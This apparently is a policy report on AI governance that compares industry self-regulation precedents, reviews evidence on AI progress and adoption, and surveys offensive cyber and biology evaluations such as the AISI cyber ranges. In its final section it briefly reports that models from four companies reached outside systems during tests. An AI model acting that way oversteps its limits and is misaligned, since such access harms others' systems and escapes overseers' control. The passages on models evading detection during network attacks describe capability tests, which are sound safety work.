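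The worry about future access is the most serious of these, because it would affect even honest evaluators with impeccable backgrounds. Companies would have much less influence over evaluators if a supervising body assigned them and paid them from a levy on all the labs. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at a lab or know someone who does, so excluding them all would leave very few competent evaluators.

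### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have tried versions of self-regulation for decades, with very different results. In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that its members had to adopt, but it did not penalise members that fell behind in implementing them.

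Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 American chemical plants, owned by some 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal government by how poisonous each chemical is, then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme. Once it was running, its members improved more slowly than firms outside it.

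That is surprising, because dirty plants usually have more cheap improvements left to make. But firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the data don't show. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in a 2013 study of 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. A likely explanation is that firms that lagged behind could benefit from Responsible Care's good reputation without paying for cleaner equipment.

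### The nuclear operators' institute

The nuclear industry did much better. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the companies that ran American reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of all the companies, so a chief executive with a bad plant has to face peers who know its grade. Poor grades can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

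The sociologist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the core of his explanation, which is that another meltdown anywhere might have closed every reactor in the country, so each company had a strong interest in the others' safety. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The decline can't all be credited to INPO, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident and there was no group of reactors outside INPO for comparison.

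Peer pressure also had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then wrote a scathing report on the company's management, and the company's leaders left the following year. Rees concluded that INPO's persuasion worked partly because everyone knew the NRC could take much harsher action.

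Unlike FINRA, INPO has no agency approving its rules. Thomas calls it an unsupervised self-regulatory organisation in an industry that a government commission also watches closely. The nuclear example therefore supports having both government and private inspectors more strongly than it supports replacing government inspectors with private ones.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Amodei prefers the comparison with aviation, but the FAA doesn't test every part of an aircraft itself. It lets manufacturers' engineers approve much of the design on its behalf, because it has never had enough staff to do all the work. For decades, aviation's safety record steadily improved under this arrangement.

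The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of how supervised self-regulation can fail. Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and it added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. During development, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful but did not tell the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and another from Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

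The House Transportation Committee's investigation, published in September 2020, cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did approval work for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39 per cent reported feeling undue pressure. Congress changed the law in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the individual engineers who act for it, and a manufacturer that pressures them faces penalties.

The FAA had legal power over Boeing throughout, including the power to refuse approval, but it lacked information. A supervisor that learns about a product only from its maker can have strict rules and still approve something dangerous. An AI agency that reads the industry body's reports but never runs its own tests would be in the same position.

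### FINRA's own record

FINRA and its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), have had scandals too. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 of the most heavily traded Nasdaq shares in 1991 and found that for 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 3/8. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, which customers paid, at 25 cents or more. The NASD, which regulated the dealers, had not stopped the practice. After the study came out in 1994, the SEC investigated, criticised the NASD and, as Thomas notes, required more outsiders on its board.

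Bernard Madoff's fraud lasted for decades, although he ran a member firm. He was also an insider who had been chairman of Nasdaq. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite repeated tips, so the case does not support relying on a government agency alone.

Everyday misconduct may be more informative than famous frauds. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, uses FINRA's public records on about 1.2 million people registered as financial advisers between 2005 and 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and a third of those were repeat offenders. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those who did found another in the industry within a year.

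These figures suggest that FINRA is too forgiving, though they don't show that an ordinary government agency would be stricter. The figures are available only because FINRA publishes disciplinary records. An AI body that kept its findings secret, as INPO does, would be much harder for outsiders to correct.

### Which conditions hold for AI companies

Self-regulation worked best when members faced real penalties, when one member's accident would hurt them all, and when a government regulator with its own powers and information backed the industry body. AI companies only partly meet these conditions.

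The September accord has no penalties, and the Frontier Model Forum can't punish anyone. Congress could add penalties by statute, but they would still be awkward to use. FINRA can expel one of 3,000 brokerage firms and few people will notice, but an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, and suspending a leading model would disrupt millions of users. Thomas sees the small number as an advantage because each lab would get far more attention. That would help discover violations but wouldn't make anyone more willing to punish them, so fines that rise with revenue are probably more useful than bans.

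The labs share some of the risk of an accident. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and a catastrophe would probably bring harsh rules for all of them. But Bhopal frightened the whole chemical industry too, and members of Responsible Care still neglected the everyday pollution that nobody would trace back to the programme. Most nuclear companies sold electricity in separate territories, so they could teach a neighbour to run a safer plant without losing customers. AI companies lack that advantage. A business that loses confidence in one AI model can switch to a competitor's, which gives the competitor a reason to welcome a small accident.

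The federal government can already frighten AI companies, as it did in June, but so far only by improvising. The independence of CAISI, the obvious agency to supervise an industry body, is also in doubt. CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An industry body under a politicised agency might treat labs according to their standing with the president.

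A law could create penalties and an agency with its own testers, but it can't stop AI companies from competing with each other. The nuclear industry's record is therefore too hopeful a guide to AI, and FINRA's uneven record is more realistic. The voluntary first phase of the Hassabis plan is closer to Responsible Care than to either, because a lab could take part for its reputation and ignore an unwelcome result. Congress could reduce that risk by setting a date in the original statute for the tests to become compulsory, rather than leaving the timing to the labs.

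## Whether AI has developed and spread like earlier technologies

How soon governments need any of these arrangements depends partly on how fast AI is improving and how fast people are adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat these separately, and the evidence up to December 2026 supports them on this point. The models have improved very quickly, while their effect on the wider economy is still small and hard to measure.

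### How fast the models have improved

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring ordinary paid work. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same written brief and files that the professional had. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equal.

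In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 projects private for testing, and on a set of that size the increase would be from about six projects to about 95. Anthropic's figures for two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were about 21 per cent, roughly half the record.

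The index leaves out physical work and any project that requires talking to people, which make up a lot of what most employees do. And a client who can't tell the acceptable 41 per cent from the rest still has to check everything.

METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, so a model with a four-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

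METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on a later update, horizons doubled about every 3.5 months among the more recent models in that update, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier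 than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

In November 2026, METR published new results that added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes continued exponential growth on some tasks but weaker results where the work needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Nevertheless, the best recent models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task within a year.

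### The sevenfold figure

The most dramatic recent number is for pretraining loss. In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next piece of a text, before teaching it to answer questions. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all scored on the same unseen sample of the company's code. The loss, which measures error in predicting the next piece of code, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that a typical model assigns to the correct next piece used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

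This does not show that models' capabilities are improving seven times faster. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model is far more capable. Because the loss did not capture most of the progress before 2026, it will exaggerate any change of pace afterwards.

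The break may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, part of the jump is catching up and won't continue. The small size of OpenAI's sample of unseen code is another reason for caution.

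Broader indexes, which combine many tests into one score, have changed much less abruptly and show no break comparable to the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did find strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

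### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Fast progress is much more damaging to the normal technology thesis if AI itself is causing it. There is decent evidence that AI helps with parts of AI research. In February, METR (2026) found that newer models made software developers faster, whereas the models of early 2025 had slowed experienced programmers down. It later randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a single pilot on one task, and a computer can easily check the result.

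*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested a skill that is supposed to be harder for AI, choosing which experiment to run. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

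This bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that experiments limit AI progress, because a model that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. But running a laboratory involves much more than these eight tasks, and METR's staff were much less impressed when models had to design something whose quality nobody could score automatically.

The best-known estimate for a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but said it had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders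 can't judge how well it supports the conclusion. The result may also depend on the index used. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which would make it more sensitive to the skills that have improved most.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), gives a good alternative explanation for why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted the same change in training methods that OpenAI had made a year earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused it. Each company has had one doubling, but a feedback loop in which AI keeps speeding up AI research should eventually produce a second at the same company.

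Google has given two accounts of its own AI progress. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that this progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

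The two statements are partly compatible. AI could do much of the work on each new model while the pace of improvement stays the same, perhaps because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining faster releases, and a lab can release models more often without improving them more in a year. But the October statement lists the causes of the lab's best recent result, and AI research assistance is not among them. If Kavukcuoglu was also referring to that result, the two accounts conflict. The October account deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, at least until Google publishes newer measurements.

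OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. After testing Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that month, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

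### Capable but unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the gap between what models can do and how firms use them to the models' unreliability. Working with Stephan Rabanser and others, they tested this explanation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026). The paper replaces a single success rate with twelve measures in four groups: whether an agent does the same thing each time, whether it copes with small changes to the task, whether its failures are predictable, and how bad the failures are. Across 14 models, large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability.

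Firms care about small error rates because errors compound over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and can't repair its mistakes will finish a ten-step job correctly about 82 per cent of the time, and a 50-step job only 36 per cent of the time. An agent that detects its errors does much better, which is one reason steady gains on single steps can suddenly make long jobs practical.

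Newer models have since overtaken those in the February results, but the problem remained in November. OpenAI gave figures on its employees' real tasks in *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up to its September post with the same main title. Its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

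Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data with forecasts based on METR's time horizons. Extrapolating from test scores gives the leading model a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. At OpenAI, then, an agent can finish a task of several hours nearly half the time, but it reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

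Critics told Naam that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies and that some real tasks are impossible for anyone. Both replies are reasonable, and the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation rather than a measurement. Even so, it would take an enormous number of impossible tasks to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Epoch AI found something similar on a small scale when it tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

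### How fast people have taken it up

By number of users, a crude measure, AI has spread faster than any earlier general-purpose technology. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. The internet reached a billion users in 2005, ten years after it opened fully to commercial traffic, and that count included people who went online much less than once a week. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

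The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming made a closer comparison in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, counting American adults who used each technology at all. The old figures for electricity instead count homes with a connection, which favors electricity in the comparison because it treats everyone in a wired home as a user.

| Technology | Starting point | Years later | Share of Americans or American homes |
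|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3 | 55% of adults under 65 |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 3 | 30% of adults |
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 3 | 20% of adults |
| Electricity | Edison's first New York power station, 1882 | 17 | 3% of homes |
| Electricity | Edison's first New York power station, 1882 | 38 | 35% of homes |

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of comparison because a personal computer cost thousands of dollars, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, and asking one question a month counts as use. They are right that how intensively people use AI matters. Bick and colleagues estimated that Americans used generative AI for only 5.7 per cent of their working hours in August 2025. But the low cost of trying AI is also a real difference from electricity, which reached a house only after someone laid a cable to it.

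Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau's regular survey found that under 4 per cent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023 and about 10 per cent did two years later. When the bureau broadened the question to cover AI in any business function, the share rose to roughly 18 per cent at the end of 2025. Even these figures probably overstate how much has changed, because the survey counts a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

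### Productivity and jobs

Electricity took decades to make factories more productive. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained that owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The large gains came after they gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and factory productivity surged only in the 1920s.

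On that timetable, AI is still at the stage when factories ran electric motors in buildings designed for steam engines. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that constructing data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent with the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure is low because most of the money goes on imports. Neither figure includes gains from using AI, and Furman called the signs of those "debatable and not large".

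The labour market looks similar. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, though payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count could be too high, because companies may prefer to blame job cuts on AI rather than on falling sales. It could also be too low, because it leaves out firms that stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

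### Which predictions have held

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow economic change has held so far, but it has hardly been tested. The AI Futures Project expected rapid change only after superintelligence, which nobody has built, so both sides predicted the small productivity gains of 2026. The user numbers count against the comparison with electricity more than against the thesis, which always separated trying a product from reorganising work around it. The numbers also don't distinguish use in medicine or the courts from help with homework, so they can't show whether AI is spreading slowly where mistakes hurt people.

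The critics have done better on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that test scores are a poor guide to usefulness at work, and data from inside OpenAI still support them. But the best result on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real commissions, rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, so AI is not improving only on artificial tests. The steepest forecasts also look wrong. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario implies horizons more than 100 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google see internally.

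Whether AI will recursively improve itself remains unsettled. A single doubling in the pace of progress is consistent with both the start of a feedback loop and Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI's share of research will grow gradually. It is too early to judge the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast of two to ten years. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds and progress doesn't speed up again, that would be strong evidence for the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

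## Whether recent models can be used as weapons

Unreliability puts businesses off AI agents because a firm that gives an agent a long job wants a correct result nearly every time. It matters much less to a hacker, who can keep restarting the job and needs only one success. An agent that breaks into a network in 30 per cent of its attempts has a 97 per cent chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts, if the failures don't alert anyone.

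The evidence about hacking is much better than the evidence about biological weapons, mainly because testers can stage a complete attack on a network without hurting anyone.

### How a cyber range works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, at first relied largely on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these challenges are too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represent the monitoring real defenders do. A real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can ruin the rest.

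AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. Each run has a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In one range, The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

A range measures what a model can do when somebody tells it to attack. It doesn't measure whether the model would attack unprompted, or whether an ordinary customer could get past the safeguards the developer adds before release.

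### AISI's results from April to December 2026

Until April 2025 no model could solve AISI's expert-level puzzles. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack a factory.

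OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well. Its first score on The Last Ones was 2 of 10, according to gentic.news. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives 3 of 10 from a later report, but the difference is too small to matter.

Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Luck could explain much of the improvement from three to six on The Last Ones, because each version had only ten runs. The result on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had finished it before.

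In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* cautioned that this could be a single jump, but the results AISI published in December make that less likely.

Those results come from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI planted a weak route in its earlier ranges but not in this one, so a model has to find its own. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed its design. The work took five months. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post in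 which AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is a poor explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's results, because a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12.

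| When AISI reported | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
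| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Many headlines gave the time of the fastest run, 5 hours 18 minutes. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The price is probably more important than the speed, because a hundred such attacks at $168 each would cost less than $17,000.

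AISI was also struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its top category. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI considers the Zero Energy results good support for the rating.

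### What the ranges leave out

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders. A model could set off alarms without anybody blocking it, so the 12 successes don't show that it could stay hidden in a real company's network. Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI models, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the two were almost level on evading detection, at 52 and 51 per cent. Models' ability to stay hidden may therefore be improving much more slowly than their ability to break in.

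Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but a mistake in the set-up of Zero Energy gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned, roughly what an intruder with a foothold would have. One of Windows' built-in protections was also off for technical reasons. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most and had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

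Other limits could make the scores too low. AISI describes them as "a floor, not a ceiling", because more computing power, better tools or a skilled human partner could raise them. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a customer using the public version could not expect the same results. OpenAI gives a more permissive version only to approved security users. But nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download and alter. AISI's scores are therefore a better guide to the danger from a future open-weight model of similar ability than to the danger from ChatGPT today.

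### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model only to a group of companies and other organisations responsible for important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before similar models became widely available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the cost of this initiative, Project Glasswing, at more than $100 million.

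Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it. Mozilla used the model to check its Firefox browser and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release.

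Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. AISI's scores for the two models support the comparison, but that doesn't mean Mythos Preview is harmless. The scores show that a second company reached about the same level within weeks, so Anthropic could not have kept the capability scarce for long by holding back its own model.

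The restriction did give defenders a head start. Anthropic's partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before the company released a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 temporarily. Large software companies can fix a lot in nine weeks, but their customers may take much longer to install the fixes.

### The cryptography announcement

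On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had led each company, independently of the other, to weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Because these weaknesses are mathematical, everyone who uses the affected methods will have to replace them, whereas a company can fix a faulty program with an update.

Both companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which the American standards agency NIST chose because they should resist attacks by quantum computers. The companies had told the US government before the announcement. The Record reported that the NCSC had confirmed the discovery as new and valid, and that it concerns methods now in use. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online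 finance.

The companies withheld the names of the affected methods, the techniques they used and the dates of their discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much computing power an attack would need, or whether one would be practical. The announcement is good evidence that AI can make important discoveries in codebreaking, but weak evidence that criminals could soon read anyone's messages.

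Anthropic had reported a smaller advance in July. Its researchers used Mythos Preview to improve attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic said neither result affected systems in use. At the time, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought this was about the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already changing its cryptography and could still drop methods that failed. Green's optimism depended on AI not undermining all the mathematical problems that cryptography relies on.

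Two laboratories found the weaknesses independently, so another laboratory could probably find them too, even one in a hostile country. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. In 2022 the US government set a target of 2035 for the same change across federal systems.

### Biological weapons

Testers can't let anyone try to make a biological weapon, so they test knowledge or harmless laboratory work. These methods give very different impressions of the risk.

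Models can outscore experts on question-and-answer tests. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, has 322 difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 per cent correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. The test measures a model's knowledge, but not whether a beginner could use it.

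*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the internet. Both groups worked on biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The group with AI was about four times as accurate and outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. But everyone worked at a computer, so the study didn't test laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive or noticing a contaminated sample.

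*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research organisation Active Site, is the best evidence on laboratory skill. The researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI or with only the internet on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus. About four people (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks with AI, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) without it.

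This is mildly reassuring, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the whole series of tasks. People with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

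The participants also used models from mid-2025, and current models are far more capable. The three studies suggest that AI now gives beginners expert-level answers, but there is little evidence yet that it gives them an expert's skill at laboratory work. That is a good reason to repeat the laboratory trial with each new generation of models. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that materials, equipment and practical skill are obstacles worth strengthening.

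### Whether more attacks have followed

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, repeated the warning in a letter in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of these companies sell AI or security products, so their letter is not independent evidence.

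For a while the predicted wave of attacks did not arrive. Models from four companies had reached outside systems during tests that summer, including OpenAI's at Hugging Face, but those were accidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November British officials still saw no rise in attacks to match the record number of flaws that software makers were fixing.

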